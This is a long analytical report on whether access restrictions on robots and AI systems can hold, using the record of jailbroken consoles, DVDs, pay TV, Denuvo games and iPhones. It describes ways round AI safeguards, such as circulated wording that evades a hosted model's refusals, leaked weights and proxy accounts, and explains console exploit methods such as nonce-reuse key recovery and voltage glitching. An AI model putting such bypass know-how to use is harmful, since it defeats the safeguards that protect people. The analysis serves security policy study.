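# Whether access restrictions on advanced robots and AI systems can hold, judged by the record of jailbroken devices

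## How access restrictions work and what it means for one to hold

An access restriction is a limit that a maker or government places on who may use a product or what they may use it for. For example, game consoles run only approved games, phones install only approved apps, drones stay out of the airspace around airports, and AI models decline to help with certain tasks. To jailbreak a product is to remove or evade a restriction that its maker built in. The word was first used for devices, but according to *Jailbreak*, an encyclopedia entry by the security company Kaspersky, it now also covers methods for getting past the limits of AI models.

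The long history of jailbroken devices suggests a forecast about newer and more dangerous products. Written out as premises, it runs:

1. Users have broken the locks on consumer devices again and again.
2. The locks on robots and AI systems are of the same kind, and the same sort of attacker will go after them.
3. One break is enough to defeat the purpose of a lock.
4. So the locks on robots and AI systems will fail too.

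In his keynote speech *The Coming War on General Computation*, the writer and activist Cory Doctorow (2011) argued that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones somebody objects to. The nearest thing, he said, is a complete computer with extra software that stops its owner from running those programs. Film and music companies were the first to ask for such machines, and he expected regulators to want them soon for self-driving cars, software-controlled radios and 3D printers. He also predicted that bans on particular instructions or messages would prove "wholly ineffective as a means of prevention and remedy".

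Users have broken the locks on many consumer devices, though the lock on Microsoft's Xbox One console lasted for years. Extending this record to AI needs more care, because Doctorow had in mind machines in their owners' possession, and much AI is not in its users' hands.

### Three kinds of restriction and three ways past them

An on-device lock is hardware or software in the user's possession. Consoles and iPhones, for example, run only code that carries an approved digital signature. Anderson (2020), in the *Copyright and DRM* chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, traces this restriction partly to what happened to software firms in the 1980s. They put copy checks inside ordinary PC programs, and hobbyists removed the checks with debuggers (tools for stepping through a program as it runs), many of them for fun.

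Server-side control works through a service that the product must contact and that the maker can change or withdraw at any time. SpaceX, for example, can cut off a Starlink satellite terminal without touching it. Hosted AI models are also controlled this way, since they run on their developers' servers and users reach them over the internet. In 2008 Anderson guessed that renting out software as an online service might be the ultimate copy protection, because the customer can neither stay on one version nor run it offline. The software industry has since largely moved to that model.

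Use terms exist only in a contract, licence, policy or pledge. IBM chose to rely on them in 1969, when it separated its software and hardware businesses. It thought technical locks would burden customers and not stop clever thieves, so it left enforcement to the law.

A technical bypass gets past a restriction by defeating the mechanism itself, as the hobbyists did when they deleted the copy checks. Proxy access goes through someone who already has access, such as a subscriber who lends out a password, a reseller, or a paid go-between. An authorised exemption is access that the maker or a government grants to some users while others stay restricted. In 2010, for instance, the US Librarian of Congress exempted smartphone jailbreaking from the federal ban on breaking digital locks. Whoever grants an exemption has not been defeated, but the exemption still affects who ends up with the product,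 and a count of broken locks would not include it.

When a maker moves a function onto its own servers, hobbyists have much less to take apart, and borrowed, bought or false accounts become the more likely way around the restriction. Terms of use have no mechanism to bypass, so a user can simply ignore them, and the outcome depends on whether anyone notices and acts.

### The darknet argument

The best-known case for the premise that one break is enough comes from four Microsoft engineers, Biddle, England and colleagues (2002), in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. By "darknet" they meant the networks and technologies that people use to share digital content, from copied discs to peer-to-peer programs. They started from three assumptions:

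- Any widely distributed object will be available to some fraction of users in a form that permits copying.
- Users will copy objects if it is possible and interesting to do so.
- High-bandwidth channels connect users.

Every protection system will therefore leak popular works, because a few users, possibly experts, will get past the lock and everybody else can copy from them. *DarkNet* (2002), a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, concluded that once file sharing is widespread, a copy lock "must be perfect", because a single leaked copy can supply anyone who wants one. The post added that independent security experts had thought so for years, and that the paper drew attention partly because its writers worked for Microsoft.

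Biddle and colleagues argued that a lock's value depends on how people share copies. Even a sophisticated lock would be useless if copies reached all interested users instantly, while even a poor one would be highly effective if people shared only within small, isolated circles. Most real cases fall in between, and the researchers called for measurements of how fast copies spread.

It also introduced a distinction that is important for devices. The engineers assumed that attackers will subvert individual players and programs, so a designer should ask whether a break on one unit carries over to the others. A system is weak against "break once, break everywhere" if a break on one unit opens every unit of that class, and strong against it if nothing learned from one unit helps with the next. Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, used a similar phrase, "Break-Once, Run Everywhere", for the slightly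 different danger that protected content ends up on a website for anyone to download.

The difference between those two dangers matters for robots and AI. Once a film leaks, people can download it without having to break a lock. With a robot, only the jailbreaking method can spread, and each owner must apply it to their own machine. The method works across the fleet only if the design is vulnerable to "break once, break everywhere". If an AI model's trained parameters leak, people can copy them as they would the film. Users of a hosted model have no file to copy, but wording that gets around its refusals can circulate until the developer changes something.

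#### The DVD lock

The paper's example of a weak system was the Content Scramble System (CSS), which was meant to stop people copying DVDs. Hollywood would not release first-class films on DVD without copy protection, so, according to Anderson, the industry added CSS at the last minute. Its keys were 40 bits long, to comply with US export rules, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys, but the design was so poor that the effective length was 16 bits, or 65,536 possibilities. A Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, worked out the algorithm and wrote a decryption program, DeCSS. Industry lawyers won injunctions against people who posted it, and it then appeared on foreign websites, on T-shirts and in songs. Norway prosecuted Johansen, but an appeal court acquitted him in 2003.

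DVD protection suffered from manufacturers' incentives as well as bad cryptography. DVDs carried region codes, which tied a disc to players sold in one part of the world, and buyers preferred players on which they could switch this off. Every manufacturer therefore wanted to sell the second most insecure player on the market, which would attract customers without angering Hollywood. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2003) likewise complained in *Self-Protecting Digital Content*, a technical report by the consultancy Cryptography Research, that manufacturers profited from customers who got round the region codes and lost nothing when someone broke their products. A company that faces lawsuits or a loss of contracts when its robots misbehave has different incentives, so restrictions on robots need not fail for this reason.

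#### Renewability

The DVD break was permanent because a real repair would have made all existing DVD players obsolete. Renewability is the maker's ability to fix a broken restriction on products already sold. CSS, the DVD encryption system, did have a provision for this. After a compromise, studios could in principle master new discs that players with the affected manufacturer's keys could not decode. But weak cryptography let attackers get round that too, and Kocher and colleagues doubted that consumers would have accepted it, since it could have left every player from a major brand unable to play new discs.

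Their remedy was to put security code on each disc, so that new titles could correct old flaws. Pay television had already tried something similar. Operators kept the keys on a cheap smartcard that they could replace without replacing the set-top box. But a new card cost several dollars and subscriptions usually brought in less than $20 a month, so operators were reluctant to reissue cards more than once a year. Pirates cloned each new card within months. Anderson reports that one of the operators' better tricks was to broadcast small pieces of code that genuine cards ran correctly and forged cards got wrong. This let operators upgrade millions of cards without posting any.

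Biddle and colleagues acknowledged that by 2002 many makers of copy locks expected breaks and built systems that they could update after release. Even so, at the start of 2007 the digital rights group EFF judged the three assumptions as true as ever, citing a reported crack of AACS, the lock on the high-definition successors to the DVD.

#### Where the argument stops

Biddle and colleagues limited their analysis to "widely distributed" goods, meaning mass-market goods that go to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users. They excluded military, industrial and personal secrets, which few people hold. They also thought goods sold to corporations were less exposed, because corporations mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks.

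This leaves much of the AI case outside the argument. A hosted model's parameters sit on servers the developer controls, so they are much more like an industrial secret than a DVD. The argument clearly applies to a drone on general sale, or at least to its software. A robot that goes to a few hundred customers, all of whom the maker knows by name, falls somewhere in between.

### What a bypass costs and when it pays

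The darknet assumptions leave out money. The condition below is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. A bypass pays for each person who uses it when

F/N + m + L < V

F is the cost of finding the bypass, N is the number of people who share it, m is the cost of applying it to one device, L is a user's expected loss from bans or prosecution, and V is what the bypass is worth to that user.

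Suppose F = $500,000, m = $20, L = $10 and V = $100. If 10,000 people share the bypass, each pays $50 of the search cost and $80 in total, which is less than the $100 the bypass is worth to them. If only 1,000 people share it, each person's share of the search cost rises to $500 and the total to $530, so the bypass is no longer worthwhile. The break-even point is F/(V − m − L), or about 7,143 users. A state that acts alone and values the bypass at $10 million spends $500,030 and gets back almost twenty times that amount.

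A maker can change any of these terms. A design that resists "break once, break everywhere" keeps N at one, so each owner must pay the full $500,000. Repairs raise the search cost. If the maker closes the flaw once and the 10,000 users need a second bypass to keep their $100 of value, each user's search cost rises to $100 and total cost to $130. Bans and lawsuits raise L. Selling people what they wanted lowers V, which is close to the darknet paper's commercial advice to compete on convenience and low price. But raising F tenfold, to $5 million, prices out all 10,000 ordinary users while still leaving the state about $5 million ahead.

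Pay-TV piracy gives a real figure for F. According to Anderson, the British pirate Chris Cary had a Canadian company reverse engineer Sky TV's smartcard for $105,000. Spread over a hypothetical 10,000 forged cards, that would be $10.50 a card, less than many subscribers paid for a month. L was considerable. Sky's consultants placed a spy in Cary's Dublin sales office, the company brought a private prosecution, and when he absconded from an open prison, its detectives tracked him to New Zealand. Customers also faced some risk. One cable station advertised a free T-shirt and hid the phone number from legitimate viewers, so callers identified themselves as users of pirate cards.

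The condition's weakness is that it assumes users split F, when often somebody else has already paid it. The hobbyists who stripped copy checks for fun gave the results away. In such cases each user faces only m and L, $30 in the example, however few users there are. A state could have the same effect by publishing a bypass. Proxy access fits the condition fairly well, with F as the trouble of finding a go-between and m as the go-between's fee.

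### Holding as a matter of degree

A restriction holds for a certain time, against certain attackers, and on a certain share of units. Two people can disagree about whether the same lock failed because they are assuming different periods, attackers, or shares.

A lock that is always cracked eventually can still serve nearly all of its purpose if it holds long enough. The clearest example is Denuvo, a lock on PC games that came out in 2014. For years crackers had to take each game apart separately, work that could last months. William Volckmann studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, the main PC games shop, between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. TechSpot reports from the same study that a crack soon after launch cost a game about 20 per cent of its total revenue, while games whose lock lasted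 at least 12 weeks lost essentially nothing to piracy.

TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* describes how pirates changed their method of attack in early 2026. They began to use software that runs beneath the operating system and gives false answers to Denuvo's checks, without changing the game itself. They could then bypass the protection on new games within hours of release. At first, users had to switch off important security protections on their own computers, which put them at risk. Maruccia's *Denuvo may have reached the end* reports that every known Denuvo game, apart from some virtual-reality titles, had been cracked or bypassed. Irdeto, which owns Denuvo, promised updated versions. This is an example of renewability, but a repair does little for a game whose launch weeks have passed.

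Irdeto's side also went to court. In September 2026 Denuvo sued an unidentified cracker known as voices38 over 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). The cracker replied on Reddit that everything would "continue as normal". DenuvOwO, the group behind many of the new bypasses, announced its end after Irdeto went to court to learn the identity of voices38, reports Sobiraj (2026) in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*. The cracker and the group were equally able to break the lock, but they responded very differently to the same legal threat.

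The clearest vocabulary for describing which attackers a restriction can stop comes from work on protecting AI models from theft. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and sets out a security level to match each. The talk *Security*, hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes the lowest level as defence against amateurs, the middle one as defence against cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and the highest as defence against a state's hackers when they are attacking a priority target. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to research know-how, and describes protection only in relation to a specified class of attacker. Pay-TV operators arrived at a similar position by trial and error. After they built proprietary encryption into the card's processor,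 only a handful of laboratories could still attack it, and the industry hired some of those and watched the rest.

The share of units that a break affects varies just as widely. DeCSS worked on DVDs in general. Sky TV, by contrast, was losing about 5 per cent of its revenue to pirate cards in mid-1995, which was expensive, but the business survived.

### Why some locks can leak and others cannot

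A seller can tolerate leakage of that order. Kocher and colleagues compared copy protection with credit cards. Magnetic stripes were fundamentally insecure, but card networks kept fraud below 0.1 per cent of transaction volume by detecting it and responding. Sellers can tolerate a much higher rate of piracy, they argued, because an illegal copy represents a lost opportunity to sell, while card fraud takes actual money. The DVD supports their argument, since Disney was making most of its money from DVD sales by 2008 even though the format's copy protection had been thoroughly broken.

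The calculation changes when the harm is rare and severe, because a lock can hold on most robots and still fail to stop the few owners who intend that harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a maker sells a million robots, that owners jailbreak 1 per cent of them, and that 100 of the million owners intend a serious attack. Those 100 value the bypass more than owners who want to tinker, so they are more likely to jailbreak their robots. If jailbreaking were spread evenly among owners, the lock would stop 99 of the 100 attackers. But all 100 could be among the 10,000 jailbreakers, and then the lock would stop none of them, even though it held on 99 per cent of the robots.

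Fixing a broken restriction also helps less with advanced robots and AI systems than with consumer devices. A company that loses sales to a jailbreak can win them back with an update, but an update can't undo an attack, and nobody can recall a model file that strangers have copied. RAND therefore sees no value in securing particular copies of an AI model once the model is publicly available.

Some severe harms require many machines, and a restriction that can be bypassed still partly protects against those harms. An army that wants thousands of jailbroken machines can spread the cost of finding a bypass across all of them, but it must pay the cost m of jailbreaking each one. It must also find a new bypass each time the maker repairs the flaw on machines that still take updates.

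## Game consoles from the PlayStation 3 to the Xbox One

A game console is one of the hardest products to lock. PC security engineers can usually assume that the owner is an ally, but on a console the owner is the attacker, as the Microsoft engineer Tony Chen explained in a talk that 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* summarises. The owner can open the case, wire instruments to the circuit board and try as many times as they like. Makers lock consoles anyway because they sell them below manufacturing cost and earn the money back on games, so widespread piracy can threaten the whole company. Companies that sell locked drones or robots are in much the same position.

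### Signed code and the chain of trust

Early consoles checked the cartridge or disc but not the code on it. According to Prado's *Breaking the console*, the first PlayStation (1994) checked for a mark on the disc that ordinary CD writers could not reproduce. Hobbyists and small companies built modchips, small circuits that were soldered to the board and faked the mark, so the console ran whatever the disc held. The original Xbox (2001) was one of the first major home consoles to check the code itself.

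The console used digital signatures to ensure that it ran only approved programs. These signatures depend on two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The maker keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature for each approved program. The console holds the public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. If anyone changes the program, the check fails and the console refuses to run it.

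An attacker could tamper with the program that performs that check, so consoles use a chain of trust. When the power comes on, the processor runs a tiny program in the boot ROM, which is read-only memory built into the chip. That program checks the signature of the next program before starting it, and the next program does the same for the one after. The chain continues through the hypervisor (a layer that supervises the operating system) and the operating system to the game.

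The maker can update every link in the boot chain except the first, the boot ROM, so a flaw there stays in every console already sold. A flaw in a later link is less serious, because the maker can fix it with an update and block consoles that have not installed the update from its servers.

A valid signature shows who approved a program but does not prevent bugs in it. Prado describes games for the original Xbox that failed to check the length of a saved game, so an oversized file could take over the program. Because those games ran with the same privileges as the core of the operating system, a flaw in one game was enough to give hackers control of the whole console. Hackers got into Nintendo's Wii in a similar way, through a Zelda game that mishandled an overlong name for the hero's horse.

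### How long the locks lasted

The usual figures come from a table that the programmer Michael Steil showed at a hacker congress in 2007 and updated in *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010). Four members of the hacker group fail0verflow reused it in their December 2010 talk, *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010). In the table, "homebrew" means programs that hobbyists write without the console maker's approval.

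| Console | Launch | Time to first break | Purpose | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameCube | 2001 | 12 months | homebrew | piracy |
| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | Linux, homebrew | piracy |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | 6 months | homebrew | piracy |
| PSP | 2004 | 2 months | homebrew | piracy |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | Linux, homebrew | leaked keys |
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month | Linux | piracy |
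| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 years | piracy (Steil); homebrew and piracy (bushing and colleagues) | homebrew (Steil); piracy (bushing and colleagues) |

Steil counts a console as hacked when outsiders can run their own code on it, which excludes a good deal of piracy. For example, the table omits a 2006 hack that altered the software of the Xbox 360's disc drive so that it accepted copied games. Felix Domke, who hacked the same console for homebrew, defended the omission in the comments under Steil's post, saying that the drive hack was separate and did not let anyone run new programs. A games publisher would probably have counted it.

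There are several plausible dates for the Xbox 360's jailbreak. Pirates broke the disc drive's protection in 2006, and homebrew followed about a year after the console's launch. In 2011 two hackers found a way to disturb the processor at start-up with cheap hardware, which Microsoft could fix only in later versions of the console. Rob (2026) reports in *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years* that the first lasting modification to need only software came out in October 2026.

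For the PlayStation 3, bushing and colleagues first gave the time to hack as four years, then as 12 months, counted from when Sony "closed" the console by dropping Linux support. By starting the second count there, they assumed their own explanation, that nobody was really trying to hack the console before it was closed.

These dates don't show how many owners used a break. The same slides list 73 million Wiis sold and 1 million users of the Homebrew Channel, the main program for running unofficial software, which is about 1.4 per cent of consoles. The Wii's lock was broken after a month, and Nintendo had updated the console nine times.

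### Did Linux protect the PlayStation 3?

Steil saw a clear correlation between how well a console was secured and how long it took to hack, with two exceptions. The GameCube was weakly protected but lasted a year because hackers were busy with the more powerful Xbox. The PlayStation 3 had roughly the same features on paper as the Xbox 360 but lasted four times as long. He attributed this to OtherOS, an option that let any owner install Linux. Linux ran under a hypervisor that blocked access to some of the hardware, but the access that remained seemed to be enough for hobbyists.

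Fail0verflow made the same argument, and GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* reports that the group named the loss of Linux as its motive. The order of events matters here:

- September 2009: Sony releases a slimmer PlayStation 3 without OtherOS.
- January 2010: George Hotz, already known for hacking the iPhone, gets into the hypervisor of an older model by way of OtherOS, but cannot turn this into a working break of the security system.
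- April 2010: Sony removes OtherOS from older models in an update that owners need for online play.
- August 2010: a company announces PSJailbreak, a USB device that lets the console run copied games.
- December 2010: fail0verflow shows how to recover Sony's signing keys.

Rob Fahey argued in *Deep Insecurity*, on GamesIndustry.biz, that the group's account was too idealistic. He wrote that plenty of people had attacked the console while it still ran Linux, and that modchips were a big business. Fail0verflow's own timeline lists an earlier exploit that reached the graphics chip from inside OtherOS, so even the hobbyists were not entirely content with what Sony allowed them. Fahey also pointed out that Hotz's work came before Sony removed Linux, and that Sony removed it because of that work. A reply under Steil's post countered that Hotz had started after the slim model appeared. Both are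 right, because the slim model came without Linux before Hotz started, and Sony removed Linux from older consoles afterwards.

PSJailbreak is a bigger problem for Steil's claim that piracy did not motivate the hackers. Its makers were selling a product, and Steil conceded that this was the first time a company had hacked a console before hobbyists did and the first time piracy seemed to be a key motive. His own table contradicts the second point. He wrote that nobody had carried out any of the hacks in it to run copied games, but its PlayStation 2 row gives piracy as the purpose.

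The best evidence on fail0verflow's side is how bad the lock turned out to be. The hypervisor did not enforce the rule that only approved code could run. The security processor would decrypt Sony's programs for anyone who controlled the main one. And Sony had made an elementary mistake with its signatures. Its method produces two numbers, R and S, for each program. R depends only on a number m, which has to be random and new each time, and

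S = (e + kR)/m

where e is a digest of the program and k is the private key. If the signer uses the same m twice, R is the same both times, and subtracting one equation from the other gives m = (e₁ − e₂)/(S₁ − S₂). The private key follows at once: k = (mS₁ − e₁)/R. Sony used the same m in every signature. A lock with this many faults would hardly have survived four years of determined work by the people who had opened the Xbox 360 in one.

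Fahey's interpretation fits the record better than either extreme. He distinguished a small number of inventive researchers from a larger trade that turns their discoveries into products, and thought the researchers had mostly left the PlayStation 3 alone while it ran Linux. The trade's device, PSJailbreak, took over only the part of the system that runs games. Sony responded with an update, but pirates then used a leaked service program to return consoles to older versions. The researchers' break went much deeper, exposing keys that Sony could not withdraw without making existing games unplayable. The same problem had made the DVD break permanent. Hotz then published a signing key, and Sony sued him and later settled.

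Removing Linux therefore probably made the break happen sooner and almost certainly made it worse. We can't tell from one console how long OtherOS had delayed it.

### How Microsoft designed the Xbox One

Steil thought that if Sony had kept OtherOS, the PlayStation 3 would have been the first console that nobody ever hacked. The Xbox One, released on 22 November 2013, is the closest thing to a test of that idea because Microsoft let hobbyists run their own software on it and did not withdraw that access, although it also gave the console much stronger security.

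Chen had worked on Xbox security since 2011, according to Microsoft's staff profile *Tony Chen*. His team decided to trust only the main processor chip, whose circuits are too small for an owner to alter at reasonable cost. They assumed that an attacker could fake everything else, including the hard drive, disc drive, flash storage and working memory. 3mdeb reports that the team also required the console to withstand attacks that cost less than about ten games, or $600. Somebody with a semiconductor laboratory could get further, and Chen described a group that bought several consoles and scraped the chip away layer by layer to find out where to drill.

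Microsoft wanted breaking into a single Xbox One to cost more than its owner could save through piracy. The design also aimed to limit what pirates could gain by sharing a single discovery. A separate security processor supervises start-up and makes each key available only at the stage that needs it. The console decrypts a game inside the chip and keeps it in memory encrypted with a different key. An update replaces the operating system's read-only files as a whole, so restarting the machine returns it to a known state.

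The layers are also independent of one another. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of the talk on how the console was eventually broken, explains that applications, kernel (the core of the operating system), hypervisor and system firmware each have their own protection and signatures. Their keys change from version to version, so a hacker who breaks one version has to start again to decrypt or run later updates and games.

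Since 2016, Xbox One owners have been able to pay about $20 for an official developer mode in which they can install homebrew, including their own applications and emulators (programs that imitate older machines). According to Xbox One Research, a documentation site run by enthusiasts, the hypervisor keeps this mode apart from normal use, with almost no shared files. Sony's OtherOS had offered hobbyists something similar on the PlayStation 3, but it was much less well isolated and gave Hotz a way into the hypervisor.

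People did find flaws in the Xbox One. ConsoleMods Wiki's *Xbox One:Scene History* lists, among others, a 2017 trick for editing saved games, which its finder published only after Microsoft had fixed it, and a way to gain extra rights in developer mode that worked for ten days in 2019. The most serious was Collateral Damage, an attack on the kernel of the Xbox One and its successor, the Xbox Series, which worked on three system versions. Microsoft then closed the hole and withdrew the application hackers had used to get in (Xbox One Research, 2024).

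De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* reports that one of the developers of Collateral Damage, a kernel exploit, said it was not a jailbreak. It controlled only the compartment in which apps run, which developer mode already opens. Lander Brandt, who worked on the exploit, wrote in the Hacker News thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* that neither he nor his co-author had thought it would let anyone get at decrypted games, but other enthusiasts managed to extract them. The claim that the Xbox One went unbroken for twelve years is therefore true of the console's chain of trust but not quite true of its games.

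### The 2026 break

In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented Bliss, a complete break of the Xbox One's security, at the RE//verse conference. He attacked the boot ROM, the one part of the boot process that Microsoft cannot update. "If we compromise the boot ROM, we compromise everything," he said, according to Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived* (2026).

The boot ROM has about 19 kilobytes of code, and a commenter in crtasm's thread who had studied the talk wrote that it contained no bugs. Gaasedelen got past it by very briefly disturbing the chip's power supply, which can make a chip skip or garble an instruction. He needed two of these disturbances, one after the other, at exactly the right moments. Microsoft had anticipated such attacks and had added random delays to make the timing hard to find. It had also disabled the signals that would normally show how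 far start-up has got.

The attack on the Xbox One requires two disturbances to succeed in the same attempt. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the chance of each at about 1 per cent, so both succeed in about one in 10,000 attempts. Finding workable settings took up to millions of restarts. A successful attack gives control over everything that runs after the boot ROM, including the decryption of games and firmware, and no update can prevent this.

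The attack is poorly suited to piracy, though. Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* (2026) explains that each owner would have to solder a small controller to the circuit board and remove parts from it. Gaasedelen demonstrated the attack only on the original 2013 model, and KitGuru reports that it does not affect the later Xbox One S and One X or the Xbox Series consoles. The commenter thought someone could perhaps turn it into a modchip, but that start-up might take a while and Microsoft's servers could still identify a console as a 2013 model and treat it as suspect.

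Nintendo's Switch, released in 2017, also had a flaw in its boot ROM that Nintendo could not repair on units already sold. But that flaw was an ordinary programming error, and owners of early units could exploit it with a cable and a piece of wire. Two consoles can thus have equally permanent flaws at the same point in the boot chain, even though one can be exploited at home in a weekend and the other requires laboratory equipment. For a maker worried about large numbers of jailbroken machines, how hard the flaw is to exploit matters more than whether anyone has ever exploited it.

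### Good design or too little interest?

By the time of Gaasedelen's talk, the Xbox One had lasted more than twelve years, three times as long as the PlayStation 3. Several people attribute this to hackers' lack of motivation rather than to the lock. *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026) puts the console at the bottom of hackers' priority lists. Most of its games also came out on PC, often in better versions, and pirates could get them more easily there. According to the YouTuber Modern Vintage Gamer, cited by Kotaku, developer mode removed much of the remaining motivation, since many jailbreakers want emulators.

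The PlayStation 4 went on sale in the same month as the Xbox One and is a partial control. It sold twice as many units, had more games that PC owners could not play, and offered no comparable developer mode. Hackers had jailbroken it by 2016, according to Kotaku. Their stronger motive could explain this, but the two consoles' locks also differed, and that could explain it equally well.

Collateral Damage provides slightly better evidence for separating the effects of weak interest and good design. On the PlayStation 4, hackers got in through the web browser and then took over the kernel, which was enough for a jailbreak. On the Xbox One, Kirkpatrick and Brandt also took over a kernel, but this only got them into a compartment that any owner could have entered for $20. They had the motive and the skill, but the design limited what they gained. However, their attack came more than ten years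 after launch. If as many people had been probing the Xbox One as were probing Sony's consoles, someone would probably have got that far much sooner. The best guess is that few people attacked the Xbox One because interest was weak, and that those who did achieved little because the console was well designed.

Permitting homebrew can satisfy hobbyists who want to run Linux, but it doesn't stop people who attack locks because they are locks. KitGuru describes Gaasedelen's motives as technical and unrelated to piracy, with an interest in keeping old hardware usable. The abstract of his talk ends with the remark that "unhackable" had begun to sound "more like a challenge". A developer mode would not have satisfied him, and a console's reputation for strong security attracts people like him.

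The attack hardly mattered to Microsoft, which had stopped making the Xbox One in 2020 and had been selling its successor for more than five years. One commenter in crtasm's thread thought that lasting a single year would have been a success and lasting the full console generation a triumph. That standard suits a product whose games lose their value with age, but it would do little to reassure the maker of a machine that can still hurt somebody in its thirteenth year.

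### The PlayStation 4 and the consoles on sale now

In the abstract of his talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) claimed that the long run of broken consoles had ended, and that the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 had both lasted close to six years without hackers cracking them for piracy or cheating. He was right about the Xbox One, his own console, but by then the PlayStation 4 had been open to jailbreakers for about three years, on software versions that Sony had since repaired. Prado knows of no public break of the PlayStation 4's hardware root, its equivalent of the boot ROM, so Chen's claim holds on that narrower test. But Chen was writing about piracy, and an owner who controls the kernel can switch off the checks that stop copied games.

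Sony's current console, the PlayStation 5, has also been jailbroken. A jailbreak called Relapse, released on 29 September 2026, works on system versions 7.00 to 13.60 on both the PlayStation 5 and the newer PlayStation 5 Pro. Sony had released version 13.60 only in late July. Bauer (2026) reports in *Neuer PS5-Jailbreak trifft selbst aktuelle Konsolen* that Sony had already fixed the vulnerability in version 14.00 on 16 September, so Relapse does not work on consoles that had installed that update.

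Owners of a jailbroken PlayStation 5 now have to choose between keeping the jailbreak and installing updates that new games may need. According to Tom's Hardware's *New PS5 Relapse jailbreak enables homebrew and Switch emulation*, the latest update to the downloaded edition of a new game, *Marvel's Wolverine*, reportedly requires system version 14.00, which ends the jailbreak. Harper (2026), in *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here, But Think Twice*, adds that Sony can permanently ban both the account and the console from its online services. Sony enforces these bans through its servers, so they still work after the lock on the device has failed. Harper also reports that hackers had obtained the console's boot ROM keys earlier in the year, which set off much of the recent work.

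The motive argument has come up again with the PlayStation 5. According to *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026), efforts to jailbreak it grew sharply after Sony announced that it would stop making discs for new games by 2028. Users have since posted about playing old PlayStation discs on the console and pirating thousands of games. As with OtherOS, Sony took away something its customers valued. But the keys leaked in the same year, and Barr offers no way to separate the two causes.

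Nintendo's Switch 2, released in 2025, has had a more limited jailbreak. Sammy Hajhamid published it in October 2026 after developing it in about two weeks with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, according to Infobae's *Un hacker desbloqueó la Nintendo Switch 2 por primera vez* (2026). Codex first tried the web browser without success, then found a usable error in a $25 programming app from Nintendo's shop. Comptoir Hardware's *Pour jailbreaker la Switch 2, il a sorti Codex* (2026) reports that the jailbreak does not reach the kernel, is lost at every restart and cannot run copied games. The app soon disappeared from the shop, though copies already installed still work. Two weeks is very little time for one person to develop a first jailbreak of this kind, which suggests that AI assistance is reducing the work needed to find usable errors.

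The Xbox Series consoles have the best record against jailbreaking of any on sale. The main public attack on them, Collateral Damage, opened only the compartment that runs apps.

Public records of this sort probably make consoles look more secure than they were. Gezine, a hacker who works on the PlayStation 5, congratulated Hajhamid but thought it "too early to burn the exploit", since publishing a flaw invites the maker to repair it. Relapse appeared two weeks after Sony's fix. Gaasedelen had code running in the Xbox One's boot ROM at least ten months before his talk, judging by the May date given on ConsoleMods Wiki. The dates in a table of first breaks show when somebody chose to publish, and an attacker who wants to use a flaw secretly, as a government might, has good reason not to publish.

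## iPhones: jailbreaks by owners, exemptions in law, and unlocking by police

An iPhone has two main locks. The first is a chain of signed code, like a console's, which lets Apple decide what software the phone runs. Owners attack this lock when they jailbreak their phones. The second is the passcode, which keeps everyone except the owner out of the phone's encrypted data. Police attack the passcode on phones they have seized, while spies usually bypass it by taking over a phone its owner has already unlocked.

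### Owner jailbreaks since 2007

Developers released the first jailbreaking tool a few days after the original iPhone went on sale in 2007. For a selection of later versions of the operating system, iOS, the table counts the days from release until a public jailbreak worked on the newest iPhone of the time. (Apple skipped from iOS 18 to iOS 26 when it began numbering versions by year.)

| iOS version | Newest iPhone | First public jailbreak on that phone | Wait | Survived a restart |
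|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (2012) | 5 | February 2013 | 138 days | yes |
| 7 (2013) | 5s | December 2013 | 95 days | yes |
| 8 (2014) | 6 | October 2014 | 35 days | yes |
| 9 (2015) | 6s | October 2015 | 28 days | yes |
| 10 (2016) | 7 | December 2016 | 100 days | no |
| 11 (2017) | X | December 2017 | 97 days | no |
| 15 (2021) | 13 | late 2022 | over a year | no |
| 26 (2025) | 17 | none by August 2026 | over 326 days | – |

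The waits for jailbreaks were shortest in 2014 and 2015, when two Chinese teams, Pangu and TaiG, were both releasing them. But Apple closed Pangu's iOS 9 jailbreak in a week, and since 2016 most jailbreaks have stopped working whenever the phone restarts, so the owner has to apply them again.

New jailbreaks also reach fewer phones than they used to. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026) reports that the first jailbreak for iOS 26 took 326 days and works only on phones with A12 or A13 chips that still run version 26.0 or 26.0.1. Those phones are the iPhone 11 family and the second-generation SE, from 2019 and 2020. According to iClarified's *iPhone Jailbreak Guide* (2026), owners can jailbreak an iPhone 12, 13, 14 or 15 only on iOS 17.3.1 or earlier, and the iPhone 16 and 17 have no public jailbreak. Apple keeps phones locked partly through its servers, which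 stop signing old versions, so owners who have updated usually can't go back to them.

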